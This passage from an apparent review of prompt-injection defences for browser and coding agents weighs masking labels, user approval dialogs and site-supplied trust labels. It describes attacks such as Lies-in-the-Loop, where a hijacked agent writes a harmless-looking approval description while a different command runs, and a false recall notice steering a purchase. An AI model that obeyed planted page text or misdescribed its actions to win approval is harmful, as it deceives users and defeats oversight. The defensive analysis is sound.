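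Nobody has yet run a standard independent test of this kind on the browser systems. Competing teams have done some of the outside checking, and they have usually found worse results than those first reported. Seip and colleagues, for example, found that inferred masking labels left far more untrusted text visible than the original test had suggested. Competitors have an incentive to find such failures, but they also choose tests that suit their own systems.

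### Whether people can judge the requests

FIDES, SPIDES, SOPGuard and INTACT all leave some decisions to the user, and several of the results assume that the user decides correctly. The best direct evidence on how well users decide is the Anthropic experiment, in which only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. If users did no better here, they would approve about 86% of the malicious requests that reached them.

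Malicious requests would also be rare. If one task in a thousand involved an attack, then at SPIDES's average of 1.84 requests per completed task, the user would approve about 1,840 harmless requests for every attack. People would probably not read each one carefully.

Approval requests can also be misleading. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) discusses Lies-in-the-Loop, an attack on programming agents in which the hijacked agent writes the description in the approval dialog, so the user approves a harmless summary while a different command runs. Weng argues that trusted code should write the description from the actual command, and that the approval should apply only to that command.

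Weng's prototype does this for shell commands and requests approval for anything it can't interpret. It let through 10.0% of 1,330 known abuses of ordinary programs without requesting approval. It marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal use as impossible to inspect, and each would trigger a request. Trusting more programs would reduce the interruptions but let more abuses through. Weng didn't test any users, so the study doesn't measure how well people would make these decisions.

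Explaining an action to the user is harder for a browser harness, because `click(42)` is even less informative than a shell command. An approval request that quotes the button's text could repeat a seller's misleading words. With a ceLLMate sitemap, the harness could instead describe the action as placing a $38 order. The user still wouldn't know that T.'s false recall notice led to the choice, unless the harness also reported which untrusted text the agent had read. None of the tests shows whether that information would help.

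### Whether sites will write the labels

Masking and SPIDES require site owners to label their pages. Nikolić and colleagues make the optimistic case that the work is small and fits a wider move towards preparing pages for agents. Villa and Tan think sites might adopt standard labels as they adopted protections against malicious scripts.

The history of those protections also supports a more pessimistic view. Researchers described Content Security Policy in 2010, and sites have adopted it slowly and incompletely, according to Iqbal. Cross-site scripting, the kind of attack it helps prevent, has ranked first or second on MITRE's list of the most dangerous software weaknesses every year since 2020. That ranking shows that having a standard hasn't been enough to solve the problem, though it doesn't measure adoption. Accessibility markup has a similar record, with detectable failures on 95.9%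 of popular home pages in 2026.

Trust labels may be harder to maintain than either, because other companies supply so much of the page. Iqbal cites estimates that third parties appear on 92% of pages and that the median site among the top thousand includes 66 third parties. Site owners also have mixed incentives. A shop wants to avoid refunds and angry customers, but it also sells the sponsored link for the copper kettle. Labelling that link untrusted makes the advertisement less likely to influence agents, so advertisers may not want to pay for it.

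The defence's developers can write the labels if owners don't. *Secure-CUA* (2026) uses handwritten rules for each application, such as one that marks the bodies of forum comments as untrusted. The harness then covers the matching regions, although the size of each cover still reveals roughly how much text is underneath. A browser maker could maintain similar rules for a few thousand popular sites, much as volunteers maintain filter lists for ad blockers, but it would have to keep up with each site's redesigns.
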